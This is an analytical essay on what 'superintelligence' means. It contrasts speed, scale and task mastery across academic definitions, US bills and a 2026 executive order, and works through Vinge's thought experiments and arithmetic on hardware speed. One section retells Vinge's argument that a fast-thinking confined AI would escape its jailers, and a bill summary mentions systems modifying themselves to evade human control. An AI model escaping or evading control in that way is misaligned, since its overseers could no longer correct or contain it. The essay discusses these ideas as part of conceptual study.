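# Superintelligence: speed and scale of information processing versus mastery of tasks

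## The question and the terms it needs

Superintelligence usually means a machine, or any other system, whose intellectual performance far exceeds that of human beings. People roughly agree on this definition, but they mean different things by "performance". Two descriptions are common, and it is not obvious that they fit the same machine. According to *Waiting for AI superintelligence?*, a January 2026 article from the computer-security news site Help Net Security, people often picture superintelligence as a tireless, near-perfect supercomputer that processes large volumes of information quickly and precisely. A September 2026 explainer in the Indian magazine Business Today describes a superintelligence as "far better" than people across a wide range of intellectual activities, excelling at mathematics, programming, language and research simultaneously.

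Some publications use both descriptions. Help Net Security opens with the second, AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across domains, and a few lines later describes the supercomputer. Its supercomputer closely resembles one in an IBM explainer (2023), which could analyse any amount of data with a speed and precision beyond present comprehension. But *Meta's superintelligence lab turns speculation into engineering*, by IBM staff writer Brodsky, describes Meta's goal as an AI that could rival or exceed human abilities across disciplines. Even the supercomputer description mixes the two ideas, because "precision" concerns how good the answers are, while the rest concerns how much data is processed and how fast. TechTarget's *What is artificial superintelligence ASI* lists the same features (more data, faster, more precise) and in the next sentence describes the machine as making better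 decisions, as though one followed from the other, which may be true but needs an argument.

American government documents now use the word in a third sense, which has little to do with processing speed or mastery of tasks. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, so a system counts whatever its speed or skill. NASA has since retitled a 2024 explainer *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), citing the order. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order changes no statute. The order gives the President's science adviser until late November to propose a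 new legal definition, which only Congress could enact and which the White House need not publish. Trump has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission will make the term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), though neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details.

### Five terms and one translator

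A translator who needs six months to put a 300-page Hungarian novel into English would finish in under two days if her mind and her typing ran a hundred times faster. The translation would be the same, with the same lucky guesses and mistakes. Only her *serial speed* would have changed, which is how quickly one system completes a chain of steps that it must take in order. The order matters because her choices in the first chapter (what to call the village, how rude to make the grandmother) constrain her in later ones.

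*Scale* is how much a system processes at once, and the simplest way to increase it is to add copies. A thousand copies of the translator, each working at her ordinary pace, could translate a thousand novels in six months, a job that would take her five hundred years alone. Each novel would still take six months. If the copies instead split one novel, each could translate a third of a page by lunchtime, but they would have to agree on how to render the village and the grandmother, and someone would have to smooth over the joins. The amount of extra work depends on the task, since a dictionary is much easier to divide than a sonnet.

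Scale can also mean more memory, or more material taken in. If the translator could perfectly recall every book ever printed in Hungarian, she would probably translate better, because she would catch the half-line of a nursery rhyme that she now misses. So processing more and performing better are not cleanly separate, and adding memory may affect performance quite differently from adding copies.

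*Task mastery* is how well a system does a given intellectual task, judged by the result. To compare two English translations of the novel, we could ask readers who know both languages which is better, without telling them how long each took or how many people worked on it. If the better one took its translator three years and the worse one took two days, the slower translator has more mastery of this task. Speed still matters for some tasks because they include a deadline. An interpreter at a summit who finds the perfect phrase an hour late has failed. On such tasks, a fast system does better work simply by being fast, and that counts toward its mastery.

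*Generality* is the breadth of tasks on which a system performs well. Our translator has more of it if she can also draft a contract and find the fault in a proof. It varies independently of mastery, and a system far better than people in one or a few domains only is a *savant*. Business Today has an example: an AI that discovers a drug faster than human researchers could, and is of little use outside its own domain, may be extremely powerful without being superintelligent. (The magazine's savant finds its drug *faster*, with no word on whether the drug is better. Even writers who define superintelligence by mastery reach for speed when they want an illustration.)

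The last of the five, *quality*, is the hardest to define. It is the ability to reach results that a lesser mind would not reach in any practicable time. Suppose the novel contains a poem that turns on a pun, and a rival translator finds an English version that keeps the pun, the rhyme and the sense. If our translator would have found one after fifty drafts, the gap between them is one of time, and a faster copy of her could close it by the afternoon. If she would never have found one, however many drafts she wrote, the gap is one of quality. Readers can judge mastery from the page, but judging quality requires knowing what the weaker translator would have done with much more time, which usually nobody has given her.

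The two ideas are hard to separate, even in writing that sets out to do so. In *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, an opinion piece for Arab News, Rafizadeh insists that superintelligence is more than faster calculation and involves a "qualitative leap". But he measures that leap by time, writing that such machines would solve problems that might take humans centuries, "if they ever could". The distinction depends on that last clause, because a human-like mind running a few hundred times faster could, in principle, solve a problem that would take people three centuries, but not one that they would never solve.

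### Fast and slow, narrow and broad

Speed and generality are easy to confuse in machines because the machines people know best are fast at everything they do. Familiar examples from outside computing help to distinguish the two. In the table, "fast" and "slow" are relative to the pace of a person at a desk.

| | Narrow competence | Broad competence |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | A pocket calculator, which gives an answer at once, to sums and nothing else | A general-purpose chatbot, which produces a letter, a recipe or a short program in seconds |
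| **Slow** | A correspondence chess player, who spends days on a move in a single game | A scientific field such as chemistry, which may take decades over a hard question and whose results serve medicine, farming and steelmaking |

The table leaves out mastery, which would need a third dimension. A calculator beats every human at long division, while a chatbot may write a mediocre letter. Being in the fast, broad cell is therefore not enough for superintelligence under Business Today's description, though it comes rather close under the supercomputer description.

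The slow, broad cell deserves more attention than it usually gets. Chemists collectively know and can do things that no chemist could manage alone, and they do them at the pace of grant applications and peer review. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI, and ASI is artificial superintelligence), use a large organisation of humans as the standard that a superintelligence would have to outdo over a very broad range of tasks. That standard does not require the superintelligence to be quick. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, briefly considers a machine with a mind equal to a human one that runs on weak hardware and is "literally slow". He thinks it far-fetched, mainly because he expects the software to arrive long after the hardware is fast enough.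 Still, the idea is coherent, and it would be strange to call a slow machine unintelligent if it outdid the whole field of chemistry.

### Three questions under one word

Much of the disagreement about superintelligence comes from people answering different questions. One question is what the word means, which we can answer by reading definitions and seeing what each would require us to measure, such as operations per second or the quality of the finished work. The choice matters because a definition that counted only throughput would have included ordinary computers decades ago. But the definition doesn't affect whether any particular machine is possible or dangerous.

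People who agree on every definition can still disagree about whether speed and scale can produce mastery, because that is a question about the world. The translator's fifty drafts are a small case of this question, and growth in computing may produce a much larger one. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate the growth of "effective compute", which is computing power with better algorithms counted as if they were extra hardware. They multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. This gives 11.25, which they round down to ten. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, enough to run ten billion copies of an AI for every copy that runs today, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

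Their more cautious calculation drops the growth in investment altogether. The computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work then falls at least fourfold a year, and a job that costs a billion dollars now would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. They call the outcome "Cognitive Industrialization" and argue that it could arrive even if the best systems stopped improving. That is scale without any gain in mastery, the thousand translators again, each exactly as good as before. (They also warn that more advanced systems may each need far more computation, which would eat into the savings.)

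It is much less certain how the extra computation would affect mastery. Genewein and colleagues note that if returns diminish steeply, effective compute has to grow exponentially for new capabilities to keep arriving at a steady rate. If capabilities instead grow in proportion to compute, exponential growth in compute makes them grow exponentially too. They do not claim to know which relationship holds. Single successes don't settle the question either. Rafizadeh cites OpenAI's report that a coordinated system of thousands of AI agents produced a formal proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Taken at face value, this shows a very high level of mastery by a very large system, but we can't determine from the report alone how much of the success came from the number of agents and how much from the skill of each one.

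Which capacity is more dangerous is a separate question from which one defines superintelligence. Someone can hold that the word properly means mastery and still worry more about speed. Help Net Security leans towards this view in computer security, advising organisations to assume that AI systems will keep outpacing humans in speed and scale, whether or not true superintelligence ever arrives. It mentions an attacker who used the coding assistant Claude Code for nearly every step of an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. An assistant could be useful in such a campaign without being better than a skilled criminal, as long as it was quick and didn't tire. By contrast, Genewein and colleagues single out adversarial situations as ones where cheap copies of an older system may not be enough, because an opponent may have the latest one. In chess, for example, a thousand average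 players voting on each move would pose little threat to a grandmaster.

### Where the distinction comes from

Business Today credits the mathematician John von Neumann with the first use of "superintelligence", in the early 1950s. But the remark Vinge reproduces, in Stanislaw Ulam's paraphrase, uses the word "singularity" and is about the acceleration of technology, and Vinge reads it as a comment on normal progress, not superhuman intellect. The British statistician I. J. Good came closer in 1965 with his "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". He defined the machine by its mastery of tasks and treated speed as a consequence. Vinge made the distinction between speed and ability explicit in 1993,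 at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind that merely thinks fast and "strong superhumanity" for one that is more than a sped-up human-equivalent mind, and he complained that most speculation about superintelligence covered only the weak kind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the word its most quoted modern definition and divided superintelligence into three forms: a faster mind, a large organised group of minds, and a mind that is better at thinking.

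## What published definitions measure

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This measures performance across all intellectual activities, compared with the cleverest person at each. A machine that beat the world chess champion but wrote worse novels than the best novelist would not meet this definition.

Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This is looser in two ways, because "virtually all" allows a few weak areas and "humans" could mean average people or the best ones. In a paper from the late 1990s, he had specified "the best human brains". Business Today quotes the 2014 version without "of interest", but the phrase matters because there are endlessly many sums, and a cheap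 computer beats everyone at them. If every possible task counted equally, arithmetic could outweigh everything else, so someone has to decide which domains people care about.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. The statement describes companies' goal as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". People could sign without choosing whether "all humans" means each person separately, as in Good's definition, or everyone together. The second standard is much higher, because an AI would have to outperform the whole field of chemistry rather than any one chemist.

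In *Levels of AGI*, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to make the vague words measurable. They grade systems on performance and generality, and deliberately ignore how a system gets its results. The performance grades are percentiles of skilled adults. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A superintelligence is both superhuman and general, whereas the chess program Stockfish is superhuman but narrow. Percentiles are clear, but they only rank systems. A system slightly better than the best human translator and one far better both outperform 100% of people, so the grades don't measure the "far" in Good's definition. The percentiles also compare systems with individuals, which leaves out anything that people can only do in groups.

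In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, calls a system a *t-AGI* if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* to do the task, where *t* might be a minute or a year. He also defines a *(t, n)-AGI*, which outperforms *n* experts working together for time *t*. The two numbers specify how much human effort the system is compared with, which is the vaguest part of the other definitions.

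Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He was defining "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI, but people often use the phrase to describe superintelligence. His system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It also runs as millions of copies, each of which takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The definition lists mastery, speed and number of copies separately, so we can consider removing each one. Removing the mastery would leave many fast workers without exceptional ability, and removing the speed and the copies would leave one genius working at human speed. But Amodei only describes a system that has all three, so his definition can't show how much each contributes.

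### A research field with ten years to work

Genewein and colleagues, who give the most detailed comparison, define a superintelligence as a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity. This excludes narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. They compare the AI with the best that a large group of human experts could hypothetically achieve, whether through its most brilliant member or a team of the ideal size, which is a higher standard than real committees reach. Millions of AI instances working in parallel can count as one superintelligence.

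The longer definition by Genewein and colleagues fixes both the time and the tools available to the human experts. People with better education and tools perform better, so "superhuman" would otherwise mean something different every decade. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence on any task by building one and letting it do the task. Under the definition, the system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many people as in a specialised research field or a large corporation, who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and culture of 2010. For 20,000 experts, that comes to 200,000 years of work.

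They then add that the superintelligence would do the same tasks in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more". The short version of their definition doesn't mention speed. Read strictly, this version would exclude a machine that outdid the entire field but needed ten years to do it. The paper gives no argument for the factor of ten and presents the whole passage as a way to give the definition "a bit more flavor", so it is probably best to treat the numbers as an illustration.

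They also consider a definition by *human obsolescence*, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. They reject it partly because people might keep amplifying their own abilities with AI, which could set the bar much higher. They also think the definition invites a mistake, as people would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile. They don't mention that a machine might gain nothing from human partners simply because it finishes before they can contribute. It would then meet the definition because of its speed, even if the partners had better ideas.

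Genewein and colleagues also grant a considerably lower bar, under which a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, and above it on none, would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. They place it between AGI, which they put at roughly the level of the median human, and full superintelligence. The idea is plausible because no person is an expert surgeon, tax lawyer and composer at once. But this system would fail Good's test, because it would surpass the best people only in breadth and tie with them at each activity.

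Speed and scale have a much larger role in the paper's explanation of how machines could pull ahead. It lists six advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power:

- They take in and put out information faster. Current language models can read several books in seconds.
- They think faster, either by speeding up each step or by doing more steps in parallel.
- They have more working memory and can memorise more.
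- They can move from one computer to another.
- People can copy them perfectly, including everything they have learned.
- Copies can share what they learn with each other at high bandwidth.

All six describe how a system processes or stores information, rather than how good its answers are. So Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by its results but expect much of it to come from processing. They also report a counterargument from the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. He argues that people have to form compact models of the world because they can take in and express very little compared with what their brains process. A machine that can take in and express far more may not need such models, and so may never learn to form them. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to give machines human abstractions to some degree, but they think it is unclear whether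 that is enough.

### Abstraction, speed and weighted scores

If Lawrence is right, a machine could read every book in the library and still be poor at the skill that Hector Zenil of King's College London considers central. In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil defines a superintelligence as a system that is flawless at abstracting the key features of data and predicting whatever can be predicted. By abstraction he means something close to compression, as when astronomers replaced long records of planetary positions with a model short enough to write down. His team tests how well systems find such models, infer causes from results, and continue or generate short sequences. He chose these tasks to avoid treating human intelligence as the standard.

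Newer versions of the leading language models did worse on this test than their predecessors. Zenil's team concluded that developers had been optimising them for tests built around human abilities, which is possible, but the result doesn't establish it. If newer models have improved at the work people give them while getting worse at Zenil's tasks, though, his definition and Bostrom's are measuring different things. Zenil's is much narrower, as it covers the kind of intelligence that is useful in science and leaves out social intelligence, at which he thinks people do better. It is also much stricter. A system that outperformed every research field on Earth would fail if it made one avoidable error, because a superintelligence "would have to be superhuman and flawless".

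*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives the most weight to processing. Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, treats AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, where intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks. But he describes superintelligent systems as ones that could run hundreds of times faster than people, parse vastly more data, hold enormous quantities "in mind" at once, and form larger and more effective groups than humans can. Elsewhere he writes of AI outstripping people in speed, data processing and sophistication of thinking, so quality is one item of three. He doesn't claim that any one of them would be enough. His proposals do treat speed as a separate problem. He wants legal caps on the computation used to run AI as well as to train it, partly to keep it from operating too quickly.

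A composite score can also include speed. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, rates systems from 0 to 1 on ten axes, such as planning, memory, coordination and "economic throughput". The overall score is a weighted geometric mean, which raises each rating to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, so a low rating on any axis pulls down the total. With equal weights, a system rated 1 for throughput and 0.1 on the other nine axes would score about 0.13, while one rated 0.1 for throughput and 1 on the others would score about 0.79. Ratings are also capped at 1, which corresponds to a reference level such as the performance of an expert team, so throughput beyond that level doesn't raise the score. High throughput alone therefore can't make a system a superintelligence, which Chojecki defines as a system better than humans at any task. The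 paper's demonstrations use synthetic data, so they show how the scale works more than how real systems rate.

Chojecki also describes a definition of AGI that takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists use to design intelligence tests. The benchmark is a well-educated adult. Processing speed counts as one ability among several, alongside reasoning, memory and knowledge, just as it does in a person's test score.

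### The word in American law

The US government's September order defines "super intelligence" by borrowing the federal definition of artificial intelligence, although Business Today reported in its explainer that the administration had yet to define the term. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the federal definition covers a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The order's definition of "super intelligence" therefore includes a service that recommends films.

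MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump explained the change to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September by saying that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". The new name already had a meaning, and Croxton (2026) described the plan in the Defense One article *'Super Intelligence'* as rebranding AI with "an existing term of art".

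The definition that the President's science adviser has to propose could draw finer distinctions. According to the text of the order printed by Hindustan Times, it must reflect the capabilities described in the opening section, where systems do more than imitate "discrete aspects of human intelligence" and help Americans achieve what was previously impossible in nearly every domain. This description is closer to performance and breadth than to speed. But it concerns the performance of people using AI, which is almost the reverse of the obsolescence definition, where people add nothing. The deadline passed on 28 November 2026, and no draft seems to have been made public by early December. The older meaning is still used outside the executive branch. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) explained superintelligence as models that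 exceed human-level intelligence.

Members of Congress have also drafted definitions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarises Sanders and Casar's bill to outlaw superintelligence. The bill covers any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or which someone could easily modify to reach that level. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the same ban as covering AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. Only the first wording would ban a system that equals people without surpassing them. The bill provides for prison sentences of up to 20 years, and both the House and Senate versions are in committee.

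The House bill also uses a definition based on processing. It would pause work on "advanced" AI systems, generally defined as those whose training used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This count doesn't measure how fast or how well the finished system thinks. Its practical advantage is that a developer can calculate it before building the system, whereas nobody can check whether a system matches people across a broad range of tasks until it exists.

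Two other Senate bills show that the vocabulary is unsettled. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarises a bill for government testing of advanced AI. In its summary, a superintelligence can operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially modify itself to get around human control. The "long periods" concern endurance, which a slow system could have. S. 2604, as reproduced by Bill Sponsor, uses "artificial general intelligence" for systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar use "superintelligence" for very nearly the same systems, which they want to ban.

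The table compares these definitions. "Numbers" refers to copies or workers on the machine's side, and a dash means that the definition has no such clause.

| Definition | Task performance | Breadth | Speed | Numbers | Humans to beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | Far surpasses | All intellectual activities | – | – | The cleverest person at each activity |
| Bostrom (2014) | Greatly exceeds | Virtually all domains of interest | – | – | "Humans" |
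| Morris and colleagues, top level | Outperforms | Wide range of tasks | – | – | Every individual |
| Ngo, (t, n)-AGI | Beats | Most cognitive tasks | Humans have time *t* | – | *n* experts |
| Amodei, "powerful AI" | Smarter | Most relevant fields | 10 to 100 times human speed | Millions of copies | A Nobel Prize winner |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Significantly outperforms | Essentially all cognitive tasks | – | – | "All humans" |
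| Genewein and colleagues | Reliably outperforms | Virtually all tasks and domains | About 10 times faster | Millions of instances allowed | Tens of thousands of experts, for ten years |
| Zenil, in Nautilus | Flawless | Abstraction and prediction | – | – | Must be superhuman |
| Aguirre | More sophisticated thinking | General-purpose | Hundreds of times faster | Very large groups | Companies, nations or civilisation |
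| Chojecki | Better | Any task | Throughput, one axis of ten | Coordination, one axis of ten | "Humans" |
| Ban bill, summary by Sanders and Casar | Matches or exceeds | Broad range | – | – | "Human" performance |
| S. 2938, in LegisLetter | Matches or exceeds | Most domains | – | – | "Human" performance |
| Executive order (2026) | Predicts, recommends or decides | – | – | – | None |

### The unstated time limit

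Most of the dashes in the speed column are misleading, because whether a system "exceeds human performance" at a task can depend on the deadline, which most definitions leave out. If a lawyer and a chatbot each have one minute to write a brief on a branch of law that the lawyer has never practised, the chatbot wins easily, because the lawyer has time only to read the question. If they have a month, the lawyer can read the leading cases, phone a colleague and rewrite the brief four times, and she may well win.

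A useful comparison between machines and people always has a time limit, whether or not anyone writes it down. With unlimited time, the lawyer could retrain, and her profession could write better textbooks and invent better tools. People could even build a superintelligence and give it the brief, which is the loophole that Genewein and colleagues had to close. If that were allowed, no machine could outperform people at anything they could eventually build a machine to do. With a limit of one second, ordinary software would be superhuman at almost every task that involves text. The limit has to fall somewhere between these extremes.

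The time people normally take can serve as a rough time limit for an exam or a game of chess, which come with clocks, but it works less well for research. Nautilus reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a mathematical problem that had been open for 60 years, and that the AI found the main idea. ChatGPT clearly did better than mathematicians had in those 60 years, although they had presumably spent most of that time on other things. Nobody knows whether a few good mathematicians working only on this problem would have needed another month or another century.

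Under a time limit, faster thinking can produce superior performance even if the thinking is no better. Let *q(t)* be the quality of the work that a person produces in time *t*. An otherwise identical copy of her that thinks *k* times faster would produce work of quality *q(kt)* by the same deadline. The copy does better if the person would have improved her work given *k* times as long, and otherwise the two tie. So on any task where people would do better with more time, a definition based only on performance also measures speed.

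The definitions also differ in whose time they limit. Ngo's wording sets a deadline for the experts but not for the machine, so on a literal reading a system that took a century over each answer could still be a one-day AGI. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by giving their humans ten years and their machine about one. But their rule only works for "the same tasks". If the machine does something the experts could not have finished in ten years, there is no human time to divide by ten. Bostrom sets a minimum speed even for the form of superintelligence he defines by quality, which must be at least as fast as a human mind as well as vastly smarter. Vinge's slow machine would therefore not qualify, however good its ideas. Zenil's definition contains a different kind of deadline, at least for predictions about real events, since a weather forecast is useless once the day it covers has passed.

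### One machine, several verdicts

The definitions give different results for a hypothetical system that performs at expert level, but never above it, on nearly every intellectual task, works fifty times as fast as a person, and runs as ten thousand copies. The September order covers it, as it also covers film recommendations. The system is a superintelligence under the summary by Sanders and Casar, and so is a single copy working at ordinary human speed. Under Zenil's definition, it stops being one when it first makes an avoidable mistake. Under Good's definition, the result depends on the time allowed, because each copy can do fifty days of human work in a day but may never far surpass what the cleverest people can do over a lifetime.

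In one year, the ten thousand copies do 500,000 years of expert work, and each copy has fifty years to follow a single line of thought. The 20,000 humans in the illustration above had 200,000 years between them, or ten years each. If the copies coordinate as well as the humans and don't have to wait for slow experiments, they could plausibly meet the most demanding definition, from Genewein and colleagues, on many tasks in a tenth of the time the humans had. They could do this without any copy having an idea beyond a human expert. They might still do worse on tasks that depend on a single brilliant idea, because the human group may include the most gifted person alive.

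A definition can settle which of these verdicts applies. That can determine whether a company has broken the law, and whether two people who forecast superintelligence for 2035 are predicting the same thing, which is why forecasting platforms write long definitions. But none of the verdicts shows whether the machine's speed, scale or expertise matters most.

Under the ban bill's second test, a system counts as a superintelligence if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. The test specifies a result but not how the system achieves it. A single brilliant strategist could meet it, and perhaps so could a million fast but fairly ordinary hackers. Before applying the test to a real system, regulators would need to know which capacities make such an outcome possible, and the bill doesn't specify them.

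## Thought experiments about fast and copied minds

Nobody can yet speed up a human mind without changing anything else about it, so people have relied on thought experiments to explore what speed alone would add. In his 1993 essay, Vinge imagines a prisoner and a dog who both think far faster than any real creature, but only the prisoner benefits from the speed.

### The prisoner and the dog

Vinge uses the prisoner to answer Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asks readers to imagine being locked in their home with little access to outside data, by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. He has "little doubt" that the prisoner would find a way out within some years of the prisoner's own time. Each of those years lasts 32 seconds for the jailers.

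This is what Vinge calls weak superhumanity. The prisoner is no cleverer than his jailers but has more time to think between their decisions. If the only obstacle is that an escape plan would take years to work out, he will soon get out. But the case assumes that a way out exists and that he can find it mostly by thinking. If a jailer takes a minute to answer a question, the prisoner experiences a wait of almost two years, with little new information to help him plan his next remark. A plan that needed thirty such exchanges would take him most of an ordinary lifetime.

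The prisoner also has to stay sane. Vinge thinks a weakly superhuman mind would "probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time", and three weeks outside are more than 57,000 years for the prisoner. Later in the essay, Vinge suggests a much tighter limit, because a mind that never grows would look like "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. Three thousand years pass for the prisoner in about 26 hours of outside time, but that is still far longer than he needs to escape.

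Vinge uses a dog to show that a faster clock has limits. He imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He doesn't answer, but he plainly expects a no. Even with that much time, the dog wouldn't arrive at geometry, so lack of time can't explain its failure. For Vinge, strong superhumanity would differ from a sped-up human in something like the way a human differs from the sped-up dog.

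The case assumes that the dog's mind does not change. Over enough generations, dogs might evolve the ability to do geometry, but their minds would then be different. The case also assumes that the step from human to superhuman resembles the step from dog to human, and Vinge gives little argument for that beyond saying that the difference "appears to be profound". People write things down, invent notation and check one another's proofs. A mind that can do these things may keep making progress with extra time in a way that a dog's mind does not. The prisoner, like the translator who needed fifty drafts, would have succeeded eventually. We can't tell from either of Vinge's cases how far a human mind could get with unlimited time.

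### A thousand years in a working day

Bostrom puts numbers on the fast human mind. His example is a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to think as the brain did. In a passage that Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces, an emulation running ten thousand times faster than a brain reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A year has about 8,766 hours, so the sum is:

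1,000 years × 8,766 hours ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 8.8 hours

This counts every hour of the thousand years, but a human scholar might work only 2,000 hours a year. If the emulation needs no sleep, it could do a thousand years of that work in two hours.

Bostrom also describes how the outside world would look to such a mind. At ten thousand times human speed, a friend's dropped teacup would take "several hours" to reach the carpet, long enough to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. His estimate is a little high, since a cup dropped from one metre falls for just under half a second, or about an hour and a quarter to this mind. Ordering the replacement would be slow, because if the shop's website took two seconds to respond, the mind would wait more than five hours for the page. At a million times human speed, the wait would be 23 days.

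The arithmetic therefore works for thinking, but much intellectual work also involves waiting. *Superintelligence 5* (Grace, 2014), a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises his suggestion that a fast mind might cope partly by being very tiny or by living in a virtual world. This would help a mathematician more than a doctor. One commenter on the notes points out that a superintelligent drug developer would still have to follow patients for years to learn a drug's effects. To a mind running at a million times human speed, a one-year trial would seem to last a million years. Another commenter compares everybody thinking ten times faster to the laws of physics running ten times slower. Email would hardly change, but crops would seem to take ten times as long to grow.

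### Neurons and processors

Arguments for expecting such large speedups usually begin with hardware. A neuron can fire about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second (2 gigahertz). Grace, summarizing Bostrom, gives this ratio of ten million and adds that signals could also travel about two million times faster between a machine's components than between neurons.

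It is tempting to conclude that a machine could think ten million times faster than a person. But the time a thought takes depends on two things, how long each step lasts and how many steps must follow one another. If a brain needs *n* steps in a row at *f* steps per second, and a machine needs *N* steps at *F* per second, then:

machine's speed-up = (*F* ÷ *f*) × (*n* ÷ *N*)

How fast a machine thinks depends on how much each step accomplishes as well as how many steps it takes per second. If a machine takes steps ten million times as fast as the brain but needs ten million of them to do the work of one brain step, the two think equally fast. A neuron can combine signals from about a thousand others before it fires, and billions of neurons work at the same time, whereas one tick of a processor may complete only a small part of a multiplication.

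In 1997 a home computer ran at a few hundred megahertz, about a million times the firing rate of a neuron. According to a comment under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil, 2024), chess programs on consumer machines could then match the top human players only if they had orders of magnitude more time. Chess was therefore a real case in which a machine with parts about a million times faster than neurons took longer than a person to find an equally good move.

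Erdil's own example is a language model running on the A100, a chip with a clock speed of 1.41 gigahertz. The model mainly multiplies large tables of numbers, and many of these multiplications must wait for earlier ones to finish. Fetching data from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 clock cycles, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. With other delays, even a tiny multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical model might need 200 of these larger multiplications in a row to produce one token, which is a word or piece of a word. That takes 20 milliseconds, or about 28 million clock cycles. The model can therefore write about 50 tokens a second, which Erdil compares to human reading speed.

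The chip can serve many users during those 20 milliseconds, but this is scale, and none of them gets an answer sooner. Erdil concludes that there is "no meaningful sense" in which current models think faster than people, and recommends comparing total computation instead. He estimates that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, about as many as one H100, a newer chip, but with 20 watts of power to the chip's 700. His conclusion seems too strong. A reply under his post puts the model at about 20 words a second and a quick human typist at one, and twenty times faster is a real advantage, though it is nowhere near ten million. (The typist may also be thinking about more than the next word.)

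Yudkowsky and Soares make a more cautious version of the hardware argument in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. They start from transistors that switch billions of times a second and neurons that fire at most a hundred times, and they supply a guess for the second bracket. Suppose it takes a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one neural spike. Then, taking one billion switches a second:

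1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10,000

They consider the figure of a thousand generous. A crude model, in which each neuron is either firing or not, would run at the full speed of the transistors, but they accept that it would probably miss too much to do what a brain does. So they allow hundreds of transistors for each neuron and a thousand changes in series as a pulse travels along its path. The number of transistors doesn't slow the machine down if they all work at once, so its speed depends only on the length of this chain of changes.

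Yudkowsky and Soares's thousand steps cover how a neuron passes on a spike, but not what determines whether the neuron fires. Nobody has established how much computation that needs, though they would be surprised if the chain had to be much longer than a thousand steps. They say explicitly that they are not predicting how much computation it would take to simulate a whole neuron. They also assume that somebody has already worked out how to make the hardware do the right computation. At the speed they describe, Bostrom's thousand years would take 36 days instead of a day.

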